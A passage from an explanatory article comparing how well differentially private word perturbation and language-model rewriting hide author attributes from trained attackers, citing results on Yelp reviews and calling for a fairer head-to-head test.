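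One likely reason is that the method doesn't alter common words such as "the" and "they" and seems to leave much of the punctuation in place. People differ in how they use both. Names and other identifiers were not the main source of the leak, because only about 1% survived in the Yelp reviews at that budget.

Changing how the method divides the budget didn't solve the problem. Meisenbacher and colleagues tried 180 combinations of settings, datasets and budgets, including some that added more noise to important words. How the budget was divided significantly affected the balance between privacy and usefulness, but the adaptive attacker's score on Yelp never fell below 75.

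Rewriting with a language model produces much more readable text, but these results don't show which approach hides more. The studies used different texts and attributes, and Meisenbacher and colleagues did not test language-model rewriting. The attackers also differed. In their main tests, Staab and colleagues and Paudel and colleagues used attackers that had not trained on rewritten posts. A fairer comparison would run the same labelled posts through each method, train a new attacker on each method's output, and test it on authors it had not seen. Until someone does this, the attackers' low accuracies against language-model rewriting are best compared with the static column in the table.
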